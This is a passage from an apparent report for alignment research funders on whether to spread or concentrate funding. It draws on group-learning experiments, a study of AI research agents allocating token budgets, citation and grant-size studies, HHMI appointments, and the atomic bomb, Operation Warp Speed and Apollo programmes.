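A field's breadth also depends on how closely its researchers follow one another. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (Derex and Boyd, 2016), 144 students in 24 groups of six each had 72 trials to improve a remedy for an imaginary virus. Each remedy combined three ingredients. Certain combinations unlocked a new ingredient, which made better remedies possible and could lead to further ingredients.

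The students could follow two separate paths of discovery, A and B. Each path led to three new ingredients, but going further required the third ingredient from both. A group that followed only one path could therefore not get past its third ingredient.

In twelve of the groups, every student saw after each trial what the other five had tried. Each of the other twelve groups was split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials students saw only their partner's work. After that, individual students occasionally visited another pair for three trials and then returned.

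None of the fully connected groups found the third ingredient on both paths, while seven of the twelve divided groups did. If the arrangement made no difference, a difference this large would occur about once in 200 experiments. All seven successful groups then combined the two ingredients. In the fully connected groups, students usually copied a good discovery within two trials, so everybody soon followed the same path. The other path then looked worse, because its early remedies scored lower than those the group already had.

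Dividing a group into isolated pairs did not guarantee that the pairs would explore different paths. In three of the five divided groups that failed, all three pairs happened to choose the same path. A funder who wants separate teams to explore different directions may therefore have to assign the directions.

The timing is less favourable to breadth. Fully connected groups scored higher in the early trials and reached their best remedy after 35 trials on average, one trial before the pairs began exchanging visitors. If the experiment had ended at trial 36, sharing everything would have looked like the better policy. The divided groups did better only once they had time to combine what they had found. A field with a short deadline would have to bring its separate teams together earlier, and Derex and Boyd did not test how early it could do this without losing the diversity.

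They also designed the task so that the best remedies required both paths. They cite an earlier experiment by Mason and Watts in which better-connected groups did better, because people could reach any solution in a single move and nobody could get locked in. The review *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* reports modelling in which an intermediate number of connections can be best, since too few prevent people from combining their discoveries. Nobody knows whether the best solutions in alignment research will combine ideas from different directions, and whether separation would help depends on that.

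### AI agents that divide their own budget

The participants in these experiments chose from options that somebody else had designed. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMESCIENTIST*, built a system in which AI agents also write the research plans. One agent drafts several plans, and another writes the code and runs the experiments for one of them. The first agent then reads the results and proposes variations. The plans form a tree, with each variation branching from the plan it modifies. Planning and experiments share a budget measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

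The system picks a branch at random, but gives better branches a higher chance. If *Q* is the average score of the results kept from a branch, and *r* is the fraction of the budget left, the chance of choosing that branch is proportional to

*Q*ᵅ, where *α* is the smaller of 1/*r* and 10.

Suppose two branches have average scores of 0.6 and 0.5. At the start, *α* is 1 and the system chooses the better branch 55% of the time. This rises to 59% with half the budget left, 67% with a quarter left and 86% with a tenth left. The system explores less as the horizon shortens, as is optimal in the bandit models, although nobody derived this formula as the optimum. A plan without results gets a provisional score based on its parent's score and the planning agent's own estimate of how promising the plan is.

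To test the rule, Yu and colleagues changed only how the system chose branches. On eight tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5, by now an old model, the average best scores were:

- Budget-dependent rule: 0.598
- Greedy choice, which always takes the branch with the highest score: 0.563
- UCT, a standard search method that adds a bonus for little-tested branches: 0.551
- Uniform random choice: 0.546

The new rule beat UCT on seven tasks and tied on the eighth, although each rule was run only once per task. A second test, on six tasks with the smaller GPT-5-mini, compared the new rule, which varies *α* with the budget, with rules that keep *α* constant. The new rule averaged 0.537, compared with 0.507 for *α* = 10, 0.502 for *α* = 0 (uniform choice) and 0.452 for *α* = 3.

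This second result is weak evidence for adapting to the budget. A moderate constant did worse than both extremes, which is odd and suggests that chance affected the scores a great deal. Much of the budget-dependent rule's lead also comes from one task, speeding up a database, on which the two runs with a constant 10 scored about 0.65 and 0.26. Without that task, the rule and uniform choice tie at 0.528, and a constant 10 scores 0.519. Yu and colleagues ran each alternative only twice per task and acknowledge that confirming small differences would take more runs.

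The agents also had feedback that alignment researchers lack. In some tasks, they were given a question about AI that published research had already answered, such as whether separately trained networks learn images in a similar order. They had to come up with experiments to rediscover the answer. After each attempt, the system scored their conclusions against the known answer and used that score to decide what to try next.

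Choosing carefully did not help when budgets were small. Yu and colleagues compared their system with AutoResearch, which keeps refining one line of work and discards changes that do not improve the score. On three programming tasks, their system tied with AutoResearch or did worse at budgets of 250,000 and 500,000 tokens. It overtook AutoResearch on the database task at 750,000 tokens. Drafting one set of new plans uses 100,000 to 300,000 tokens, so at the smallest budget one round of planning could leave the agents no tokens for experiments.

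## Statistical studies of discoveries and research grants

Databases of papers and grants cover real research problems and careers that last for decades, which laboratory games cannot. But these scientists chose for themselves whether to explore or specialise, and funders did not award the large grants at random. A strategy may therefore be correlated with success only because scientists who are already successful are more able to adopt it.

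Most of the studies measure success by counting how many later papers cite a paper. This measure is awkward for alignment work because a company can adopt a monitoring method that nobody outside the company cites, and researchers can cite a training method hundreds of times before it fails on a stronger model.

### Exploring first, then specialising

Artists, film directors and scientists often produce their best-known works close together, in what researchers call a hot streak. *Understanding the onset of hot streaks across artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (Liu et al., 2021) examined how varied people's work was around the time a streak began. In all three professions, streaks tended to start when somebody who had been trying different styles or topics settled on one. Streaks were less closely linked to a varied period alone or a narrow period alone.

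Exploring gives people more topics to choose from, and Liu and colleagues note that staying with one topic lets people build expertise in it. Sequential halving also puts breadth before depth. The result therefore gives little support for specialising from the start or for exploring indefinitely.

Luck could produce the same order of events without the strategy causing the success, because a scientist who stumbles on a good topic will usually stay with it. Liu and colleagues tested several alternative explanations and still found the association, but career records cannot fully rule out this one. Career records also make the choice of topic look easier than it was, because a researcher who is still exploring does not know which topic will lead to a streak.

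A field may explore too little even if the individuals in it explore well. In *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery*, Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues (2015) treated biomedical knowledge as a network in which each link is a reported relationship between two chemicals. From millions of papers and patents over 30 years, they inferred how scientists chose which link to look for next. Scientists mostly stayed close to molecules that were already important, and their choices became more conservative over time. In simulations on part of the network, riskier strategies uncovered the links in a mature field much more efficiently.

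The conservative strategy worked well while a network was new, which matters for alignment, where most research directions are young. The simulations also measured only how fast a field discovers links, but a few discoveries may be worth more than all the rest.

He and Zhang (2009), in *On the Growth of Scientific Knowledge*, found a similar preference for familiar subjects over new ones in three decades of research on how the proteins and genes of baker's yeast interact. Researchers tended to reach important subjects early, but this preference slowed innovation. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* reports that scientists studying compounds, genes and diseases had connected only a small percentage of the known facts. They made discoveries faster when the facts were already close together in the citation network.

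This looks like the crowding that Dasgupta and Maskin's model predicts, but some of the neglect may be sensible. Scientists may have tried many of the missing combinations, found nothing and published nothing. An alignment funder looking for neglected directions faces the same problem, and asking people in the field what they have already tried would be an easy first step.

### Whether small teams make more original discoveries

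A funder who chooses breadth will usually fund many small teams, so the strengths of small teams matter to that choice. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017) is the best-known study of these strengths. Using data on more than 50 million teams, it found that small teams tended to introduce new ideas and problems, while large teams tended to develop existing ones.

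*Nature* published a version of the study in 2019. According to *Investing for Discovery in Astronomy* (2019), a paper on research policy, the study covered 65 million papers, patents and software products, and the disruptive teams typically had three members or fewer. These small teams drew on older and less popular ideas, while large teams worked on recent, prominent ideas that small teams had often discovered. Wu and colleagues recommended supporting both small and large teams.

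Their measure, the disruption index, depends on what later papers cite. If a new paper displaces earlier work, later authors should cite it without citing the papers it built on. If it extends earlier work, they should cite both. The index is

*D* = (*F* − *B*) / (*F* + *B* + *R*),

where *F* is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, *B* the number that cite both, and *R* the number that cite only the references. Suppose 100 later papers cite a new paper, 30 of them also cite its references, and another 100 cite only the references. The index is then (70 − 30)/200 = 0.2. It runs from −1 for work that purely extends what came before to +1 for work that purely displaces it.

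Huang and Xie argued in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (October 2026) that the advantage of small teams is mostly an artefact. Larger teams list more references, and a later paper is more likely to cite at least one reference from a longer list. That moves papers from *F* to *B* and lowers the index. Among 47 million publications, the average index fell steeply as reference lists grew, turned negative at about 11 references, and levelled off near zero beyond about 30.

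To remove this effect, Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were about as long as those of single authors. The average index then rose with team size instead of falling. They also proposed a new index that calculates *D* against one reference at a time and averages the results. The mean of this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

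Huang and Xie tested the new index on six collections of celebrated papers, including Nobel Prize-winning ones. If an index measures something important, a celebrated paper should usually score higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. This happened 94–98% of the time with the new index and 26–79% with the old one.

Lin, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*, replied within the month. Wu also co-wrote the original study. They gave the example of a 1995 paper that won a share of a Nobel Prize for creating a Bose–Einstein condensate, an extremely cold state of matter, from sodium atoms. Another group had just done this with rubidium, so the sodium paper mainly extended a discovery. The old index gives the sodium paper −0.55, but the new one gives it +0.61 because the paper scores highly against several little-cited papers on earlier experimental methods.

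As in this example, the new index tends to give higher scores to papers that are cited more than their references. If *N* later papers cite the new paper and *C* cite one of its references, the score against that reference cannot be lower than 1 − 2*C*/*N*. A paper with 2,000 citations must therefore score at least 0.9 against a reference with 100, even if every paper that cites the reference also cites the new paper. A paper with 50 citations could score −0.5 against the same reference.

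This weakens the test on celebrated papers, which are usually heavily cited. Huang and Xie showed that the length of the reference list cannot explain the new index's success, but citation counts are a more likely explanation. Larger teams also tend to receive more citations, which could produce the rise from 0.19 to 0.25 without any difference in originality.

The test that deletes references has a different weakness. A paper with only ten references probably lists the work it depends on most, but if a paper has thirty references and three are essential, a random ten will include only one of the three on average. Later papers that cite the other two would then wrongly count towards *F*, and the paper would look more disruptive than it is. This doesn't affect single-author papers, because the test deletes none of their references.

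Lin and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by using papers that naturally had the same number of references (20, 30 or 40). Papers by several authors were more likely than single-author papers to fall in the most developmental 5%, especially if they had ten or more authors. But this does not show that large teams disrupt less, since a group of papers can be unusually common at both extremes. For example, Nobel papers are three to six times as likely as other papers to be strongly developmental, and more than ten times as likely to be highly disruptive.

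The two groups even disagree about whether the old index depends on the length of the reference list. Lin and colleagues found no consistent trend with list length in 9.4 million journal articles once they held team size constant. The evidence that large teams do a lot of developmental work therefore looks fairly good, but the evidence that small teams are more disruptive looks much weaker than it did in 2019.

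An alignment funder should not put much weight on either side. Huang and Xie do not interpret their result causally, and nobody has shown that splitting a laboratory into five would make its members more original. The funder also does not want to displace earlier work for its own sake. A project that turns a promising monitoring method into one that companies can use would count as developmental, but it might be the most useful project in the portfolio.

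### Many small grants or a few large ones

The studies of grants are more practical and measure how much research a funder gets for the money. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) examined university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from Canada's main funder of natural science. They pointed out that large grants are the better investment only if impact grows faster than grant size.

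Fortin and Currie measured each researcher's impact over four years by counting articles, citations, highly cited articles and citations to the most cited article. Researchers with more funding had somewhat more impact, but each additional dollar generally added less. Researchers with extra money from a second federal council were no more productive than those without it.

If impact grew with the square root of funding, for instance, a researcher with four times the ordinary grant would have twice the impact, while four researchers with ordinary grants would together have four times the impact for the same total cost. Impact grows slowly with funding even though better researchers presumably win larger grants, which should make large grants look more productive than they are.

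Funding also accounted for only 3% to 28% of the variation in impact among the 374 researchers in the sample, depending on the measure. Choosing the right people or problems may therefore matter more than choosing the right grant size.

Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2019), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?*, reviewed 92 publications on the subject, of which 24 compared funding with results. Nineteen of those looked at grant size. Seventeen found that larger grants brought no detectable benefit, worse results, or benefits that levelled off or shrank above some threshold. The other two found that output rose with funding, but did not test whether the gains diminished.

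The count of 17 to 2 makes the evidence look more uniform than it is. One of the 17 compared heart, lung and blood research grants with medians of $1.87 million and $1.03 million, and found similar citation impact per million dollars. That result favours neither size. The thresholds also vary enormously:

- At the US National Institute of General Medical Sciences, laboratories with more than about $250,000–300,000 produced only modestly more, and output fell above about $750,000.
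- At the US National Institute of Mental Health, returns on basic research grants began to diminish only above about $4.5 million.
- *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding* puts the best level for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, at about $400,000 a year for each lead researcher.

Almost half of the 92 publications were about medicine, and more than half dealt with the United States or Canada. The dollar figures are of little use to a funder whose grantees spend much of their money on computing. The general pattern is more likely to apply there, because it appears in several countries and fields.

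Very small grants also did badly. Aagaard and colleagues concluded that grants can be too small as well as too large, and the proposal for a $400,000 optimum included both a minimum and a maximum. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that research groups seem to need about five to eight members, and that there is no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient.

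A group of that size would cost roughly $2 million to $7 million for three years at the prices in this report's opening example. The funder with $100 million could then support about 15 to 50 groups, instead of a hundred pairs of researchers or four large laboratories. This estimate is loose because the figure of five to eight comes from university groups that share buildings, equipment and students with their neighbours.

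These averages can miss good reasons to concentrate funding. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that a few scientists produce a very large share of publications and impact, and that past performance predicts future potential fairly well. Some research also depends on shared facilities, such as telescopes or supercomputers, that no small grant could pay for. An alignment project that has to train large models similarly needs more than a small grant.

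The studies also mostly measure outputs that can be summed, such as articles and citations. Diminishing returns clearly favour smaller grants if the funder wants the largest total. If one adequate solution is enough, the funder needs to know how grant size affects the chance of an exceptional result. Fortin and Currie's closest measure of this is the number of citations to each researcher's most cited article, but four years of one researcher's work will rarely include a result that settles a field's main problem.

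*The Interdependence of Research Funding Concentration, Policy Priorities, and Problem Choice* studied 65,000 grants from seven British research councils and fifteen Danish funders. Topics became less diverse when funders concentrated money on few researchers and when they targeted particular themes. A funder who gives many small grants but restricts them to one problem could therefore lose some of the diversity gained by spreading the money.

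### Long appointments that tolerate failure

In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, which aimed to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. They funded the application and advised Capecchi to drop the third project. He put nearly all his effort into it, even though his NIH funding would have ended if he had failed. Within four years he had strong evidence that it could work, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for it.

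Such stories leave out scientists who took the same gamble and lost their laboratories, so *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) made a systematic comparison, following 73 biologists appointed between 1993 and 1995 by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American research funder. HHMI chooses people instead of projects and usually supports them for five years at a time. Its first review is lenient, and a scientist who fails a review still gets two more years of funding while looking for another source.

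A typical NIH grant at the time lasted three years and paid for a specific project, and its renewal depended heavily on results. Azoulay and colleagues compared the HHMI appointees with 393 scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers and mostly relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the appointees, and left out 49 people from both groups who had no good match.

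The table shows how much an HHMI appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published. Both estimates compare how the two groups changed after the appointments. The matched estimate also gives more weight to similar scientists, and Azoulay and colleagues prefer it.

| Papers, by citations | Simple estimate | Matched estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | +19% | +39% |
| Top 25% | +24% | +31% |
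| Top 5% | +34% | +55% |
| Top 1% | +44% | +97% |

The effect is largest for the most cited papers, as one would expect if the scientists were taking bigger risks. HHMI appointees also failed more often, publishing about 35% more papers that did worse than their own least successful earlier paper. If HHMI had merely picked people who were about to succeed, there would be no obvious reason for the extra failures.

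Their topics also changed. The subject keywords on their papers were newer than the comparison group's and overlapped about 10% less with those on their own earlier papers. Reviewers gave their NIH grant proposals worse scores. These findings fit the results of the lemonade-stand experiment.

HHMI's approach combines depth and breadth. It concentrates a lot of money on a few people, each of whom typically leads a group of 10 to 25, but lets them explore several ideas and drop the ones that fail. The grant-size studies address how to spread a budget across researchers, while Azoulay and colleagues examine what researchers do with secure funding. A funder could accept both results by making moderately sized, long-term awards that are not tied to a particular project.

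The study does not show that long appointments are the best use of a fixed budget. HHMI scientists had more money, and they published no more papers per dollar than NIH-funded ones. It is also unclear which part of the programme made the difference. Appointees got long terms and a lenient first review, but they also got detailed criticism from leading scientists and met every year to discuss their work. Reviewing takes so much of those scientists' time that Azoulay and colleagues doubted its quality would survive a large expansion. Alignment has few senior researchers, so it would probably reach that limit sooner.

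Some of the estimated effect may still be due to selection. Before their appointments, HHMI scientists averaged 8.5 papers in the top 1%, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners. Matching can correct for recorded differences such as this one, but not for differences in the scientists' ideas that a selection panel recognised and no database contains.

### The cost of moving scientists to another topic

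A funder who wants a broader portfolio may have to persuade people to change what they work on. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how much money this takes, using the NIH's calls for proposals on particular topics. He compared each call with scientists' earlier work to see how far they would move from their usual topics, and how much further they would move for a larger budget.

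The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that scientists mostly applied to funding calls that resembled their existing work. Being in the top 1% for similarity affected the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. More money attracted more applicants but mattered much less than similarity.

Myers estimated the cost of this change in an earlier version of the study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no figure but still describes the switching costs as large.

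At that price, moving one scientist for three years would cost $3 million, and a funder with $100 million could move about 33 people a short distance if it paid for nothing else. Alignment researchers may be cheaper to move than biologists, who have to replace animals, equipment and trained staff. Most empirical alignment researchers use the same language models and programming tools whatever their agenda. But Soares's failed attempts to get research leaders to work in the same direction suggest that established leaders are hard to move however much a funder offers.

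Targeted calls can still be worth the money. Myers estimated that they attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the additional cost. But if people apply mainly to calls that resemble their existing work, a call for fifteen new directions could bring in fifteen proposals that describe existing work as new, so the funder has to check what applicants are proposing.

It may be easier to add a research direction by finding someone who already works on it, or by training newcomers who have no earlier topic to give up. Newcomers take time to train, so a funder with a three-year horizon should look first for people just outside the field whose work is already close to the new direction.

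### Results that arrive after the deadline

In Azoulay and colleagues' data, the HHMI scientists and the prize winners published at about the same rate for three years after the HHMI appointments. The prize winners may have been slightly ahead in highly cited papers. The HHMI scientists moved ahead only after four or five years. A funder judging the programme after three years would have seen no benefit, and there would have been none if later results didn't matter.

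Alignment research may produce results faster, since an experiment on a language model can take days, while Capecchi's group needed years of laboratory work to show that its method was feasible. But slow experiments were not the only cause of delay. Several HHMI scientists told Azoulay and colleagues that they had waited until their first renewal before branching out, and faster experiments would not make people feel secure any sooner.

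No study here compares scientists who faced a deadline with scientists who did not. The HHMI study comes closest, but its scientists differed in how soon a funder reviewed their work, not in how soon their results would stop being useful. An alignment funder controls the review schedule but not the deadline, and can keep early reviews lenient even if the deadline is close.

Promising longer support may also cost less than it seems. Suppose there is a 33% chance each year that time runs out, and that the funder then stops paying. A fourth year of support would have a 30% chance of being needed, and a fifth a 20% chance. Extending a three-year appointment to five years would add only about half a year's funding on average, and the researcher would not have to spend the third year looking for another job.

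## Research programmes run against a deadline

Unlike the research covered by the grant studies, three American government programmes had deadlines: the wartime atomic bomb project, the Apollo Moon landings, and Operation Warp Speed, which developed COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. The bomb and vaccine programmes funded several approaches at once and took most of them far into development. Apollo compared its options on paper and built only one.

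### Five routes to bomb material

A fission bomb needs either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and has almost the same mass as the rest, so it is very hard to separate. Plutonium has to be made in a nuclear reactor, and in May 1942 nobody had built one that worked. The project's scientific leaders were considering five routes. Three were ways to separate uranium: spinning it as a gas in centrifuges, forcing the gas through porous barriers (gaseous diffusion), or bending a beam of uranium with magnets. The other two were reactors for making plutonium, one using graphite to slow neutrons and the other using heavy water. According to Scherer, the leaders expected each route to cost about $100 million.

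James Conant, one of those leaders, thought all five routes looked equally promising. But unforeseen delays could easily make one six months or a year slower than another, and nobody could tell which. He warned that dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously" (quoted in Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*).

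The rankings changed repeatedly between November 1941 and December 1942, as histories by the Department of Energy (2010) and Department of Energy's *Centrifuges* show:

- November 1941: a scientific committee judged the centrifuge practical and further advanced than gaseous diffusion, which the British preferred.
- Autumn 1942: the magnetic method had taken the lead. The committee in charge considered putting all its money on it, but Conant talked its members out of the idea.
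- Mid-November 1942: the project's leaders abandoned plans for a full-scale centrifuge plant and ranked gaseous diffusion below both the magnetic method and the reactor.
- Early December 1942: a review committee put gaseous diffusion first and recommended only a small magnetic plant.

The centrifuge lost its place because experimental machines achieved only 60% of the separation that theory predicted, so a plant making 100 grams a day might have needed 25,000 centrifuges instead of 6,000. Motors, shafts and bearings also kept failing at high speed. Limited research continued until January 1944. Scherer notes that the centrifuge later became the preferred method of poorer countries, so the technology was sound but could not be ready in time.

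On 28 December 1942 President Roosevelt approved a plan that itemised $500 million and continued work on several routes to an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project skipped pilot plants and went straight to full-scale ones, which led to repeated shutdowns later. According to the history blog Nuclear Secrecy, the heavy-water plants were a backup in case graphite did not work in the reactors. They cost $27 million, only 1.4% of the $1.89 billion total in Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

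### The crisis of 1944

The Los Alamos laboratory worked on several atomic bomb designs. Its designers favoured the gun, which fires one piece of fissile material into another, and expected it to work with either uranium or plutonium. A small group worked on a backup called implosion, which uses explosives to crush a plutonium core.

In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. The atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, which had come from a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator. In a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of plutonium into another, the chain reaction would therefore start before the two pieces met, and the bomb would fizzle. By July the leaders had accepted that a plutonium gun would never work, which left the project without a design for a plutonium bomb. The gun design could still work with uranium, but none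 of the separation plants was producing uranium that was enriched enough.

Lenfle argues that economists have misread what happened next. They usually describe parallel research as a race in which the manager eventually picks a winner, but the project's leaders did three other things:

- Oppenheimer moved most of the laboratory's resources to implosion within two weeks.
- General Leslie Groves, who ran the whole project, added thermal diffusion, a separation method that the project had rejected at the start. Philip Abelson had kept working on it for the Navy. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant.
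- The production committee stopped treating the separation methods as rivals and ran uranium through all of them in turn. This was possible because each plant's product, slightly richer uranium, could be the next plant's raw material.

Both designs were ready by August 1945, when the United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki. Scherer counts four of the original five routes as sustained into production, but the four that supplied the bombs were a slightly different set, which included thermal diffusion but not the heavy-water route.

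The backup design was also cheap. Los Alamos cost $74 million, about 4% of the Manhattan Project's total, and the early implosion group was a small part of that. Without the group's work, the far larger investment in plutonium would have been wasted. A funder can sometimes protect its spending on the expensive stage of a programme by funding several approaches at the cheap stage.

Oppenheimer kept the essential people and equipment when he wound down part of the plutonium gun programme, because the new measurements might have been wrong. The laboratory could restart the work at any time in the next month without losing more than a month. Alignment funders who end a grant rarely have that option, because the team finds other jobs.

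### Vaccines chosen to fail separately

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. It wanted 300 million doses of COVID-19 vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. According to BioCentury, sceptics pointed out that nobody had ever taken a vaccine against a new pathogen from discovery to approval in less than four years.

GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by federal auditors, describes how officials chose vaccine candidates. Each candidate needed promising data from animals or early human trials and had to be able to enter large trials between July and November 2020. Its maker had to be capable of producing more than 100 million doses by mid-2021. The programme therefore backed a range of approaches, but only those that could plausibly finish in time.

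Within that limit, officials wanted candidates that would not all fail for the same reason. They sorted vaccines by platform, the technology that presents part of the virus to the immune system. In testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021), General Gustave Perna described a plan for two candidates on each of four platforms. If one platform proved unsafe or hard to manufacture, six candidates would remain.

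The programme ended up with six candidates on three platforms. The table shows what became of them in the United States.

| Platform | In a licensed vaccine before, according to GAO | Candidates and outcome |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA, which carries instructions for making a viral protein | No | Pfizer/BioNTech and Moderna: emergency authorisation in December 2020 |
| A harmless virus that carries the instructions | No | Janssen: authorisation in February 2021. AstraZeneca: never authorised |
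| The protein itself, with an ingredient that boosts the immune response | Yes | Novavax: authorisation in July 2022. Sanofi/GSK: never authorised |

Endpoints News' *White House names finalists for Operation Warp Speed* listed Merck among the first five companies. Merck abandoned both of its vaccine candidates in January 2021 after weak results in early trials.

The protein platform had the best track record but produced the slowest vaccines, while an unproven platform produced the two fastest. A government that had backed only protein vaccines would have waited until 2022. But Operation Warp Speed made the opposite mistake at first and left them off its list of finalists. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the US drug regulator, criticised the omission in Fierce Pharma's *After Operation Warp Speed picks 5 finalists, experts question why some vaccines*, and the programme later added two protein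 vaccines.

The portfolio was less diverse than its range of platforms made it look. All six candidates trained the immune system to recognise the same target, the virus's spike protein, so they would all have failed if that had been the wrong target. The spike protein was the right target, but including a second mRNA vaccine or a third platform did not reduce the risk of choosing the wrong one.

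Vaccine companies saved time by doing in parallel what they normally do in sequence. They overlapped trial phases, ran some animal studies alongside human ones, and began large-scale manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. In some cases the government took on the financial risk of making doses that might have to be thrown away. Every company still gathered safety data from a small number of people before starting large trials.

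By the end of 2020 the US government had committed about $13 billion to developing, making and distributing COVID-19 vaccines. It met its goal for the first doses but fell behind on volume. By 31 January 2021 the two authorised manufacturers had released 63.7 million doses, 32% of what they had agreed to supply by the end of March. Manufacturers were short of factories, trained staff and materials, and one facility waited 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that used to ship within a week. The six vaccine candidates needed many of the same supplies, so adding a candidate did not add an independent chance of delivering doses on time. Alignment projects that compete for the same computing power and few research leaders have a similar problem.

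### Why Apollo built only one way to land

In May 1961 President Kennedy set the goal of landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. NASA considered three ways of doing it. In a direct flight, a huge new rocket called Nova would send a large spacecraft straight to the Moon's surface and back. In Earth-orbit rendezvous, two smaller Saturn C-5 rockets would separately launch the spacecraft and its fuel, which would meet in orbit. In lunar-orbit rendezvous, a single C-5 would send a mother ship and a small lander to the Moon, and only the lander would go down to the surface.

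Lunar-orbit rendezvous, the plan that used a separate lander, was at first the least popular idea. NASA's *Enchanted Rendezvous* describes how the engineer John Houbolt spent months trying to get colleagues to study it. In early 1961 a committee under George Low decided that developing more than one method would be too expensive and recommended direct flight. The committee left out lunar-orbit rendezvous on the advice of one member who had visited Houbolt. Low later called this omission a mistake. By the end of the year NASA favoured Earth-orbit rendezvous, with direct flight as a backup.

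In early 1962 Joseph Shea, a senior NASA engineer, began making the rival space centres present their studies to each other. Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*, a history of the spacecraft, describes how he and his superior also commissioned an outside study of the lander's weight. The study's estimate was 13,600 kilograms, compared with the 9,000 calculated by supporters of lunar-orbit rendezvous. Shea used the higher figure, and their method still came out ahead. The table shows how NASA compared the methods in its testimony, published in the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *NASA Lunar Orbit Rendezvous Decision* (1962).

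| Compared with lunar-orbit rendezvous | Direct flight | Earth-orbit rendezvous |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of mission success | About equal | About half |
| First landing | At least 20 months later | 6–15 months later |
| Cost | Higher | Higher |

NASA expected lunar-orbit rendezvous to cost 10–15% less than either alternative. According to Apollo Explorer, the study behind the decision estimated that it would cost $9.2 billion, compared with $10.6 billion for the alternatives, but would save only six to eight months.

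NASA announced on 11 July 1962 that it had chosen lunar-orbit rendezvous for the Moon landing. Brainerd Holmes, who ran its human spaceflight programme, told Congress the next day that the budget was too small to develop the competing methods in parallel. He also could not schedule the rocket and spacecraft, or divide money between them, until he knew which method they were for. One contractor was already designing part of the spacecraft to suit either kind of rendezvous, and keeping both options open added more weight and complexity with each new detail. Wernher von Braun, whose rocket centre stood to lose work under lunar-orbit rendezvous, had endorsed it in June. He warned that without a decision within weeks, the chance of landing in that decade would "fade away rapidly".

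The President's science advisers objected, and NASA commissioned further studies of a two-man direct flight. A new comparison in October reached the same conclusion as before, and in November NASA chose a company to build the lander, which made the decision very hard to reverse. Shea estimated, according to Apollo Explorer, that more than 700 scientists and engineers had spent a million hours comparing the methods. Even at $20 an hour, that work would have come to $20 million, or about 0.2% of the programme's expected cost.

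Apollo is an example of depth only from the start of construction. If NASA had committed to a method of reaching the Moon in early 1961, it would have chosen one that it later expected to take at least 20 months longer than the one it eventually used. NASA could choose between the methods on paper because engineers agreed that all of them would work with enough time and money. The engineers disagreed about weights, costs and schedules, which they could calculate.

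In October 1942 Leslie Groves, who led the atomic bomb project, asked his scientists how accurate their estimate was of the material needed for one bomb. He hoped to hear 25% or 50%, but they told him it was correct to within a factor of ten. He compared himself to a caterer who had to be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. When only building something will show whether it works, running projects in parallel is more useful than doing more studies.

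### Conditions for parallel programmes

The bomb and vaccine programmes had clear tests of success. Pich, Loch and Meyer (2002) describe parallel work as pursuing several solutions and choosing the best "once their outcomes are observable", and the outcomes were observable in both programmes. Engineers could measure how much uranium-235 a plant produced, and the test explosion of July 1945 showed that implosion worked. The trials of the two mRNA vaccines each showed about 95% efficacy. Managers could therefore act on the results without first agreeing on what they meant.

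Both programmes also had enough money to take each path to a useful scale. The bomb project's leaders planned to spend about $100 million on each of five routes, rather than divide that sum among them. NASA could not afford to fund several methods this way and chose one. But a few paths may be enough. Lenfle reports that research at RAND in the 1950s found that adding parallel attempts beyond three or four brought rapidly diminishing value. The bomb project's four or five routes and Warp Speed's three platforms are close to that number.

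Groves and his colleagues also had the authority to stop work and move people. They dropped the centrifuge plant less than six months after a committee had recommended pushing every route as fast as possible. They could also revive a rejected method and turn rivals into partners, which separate organisations competing for credit would have found much harder. Lenfle considers powerful central management indispensable because leaders need to see how all the paths relate to one another.

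These cases are famous because the programmes succeeded, and nobody has made a comparable list of parallel programmes that failed. Scherer says there is no systematic evidence even on how widely the strategy is used. One counterexample is the search for an AIDS vaccine. In 1984 the US health secretary hoped to have one ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since tried many designs, and large trials gave them a clear test of whether a vaccine worked, but forty years later regulators had still not approved one.

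Decisions within a programme are better evidence than its final success, because they show what a narrower programme would have produced. Backing only the leading separation method in late 1941 would have meant choosing the centrifuge, and backing only the leading plutonium bomb design in 1943 would have meant choosing the gun, but both failed. These cases show that well-informed experts can rank approaches badly even a year or two before the deadline, though they don't show that breadth usually leads to success.

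### How alignment differs

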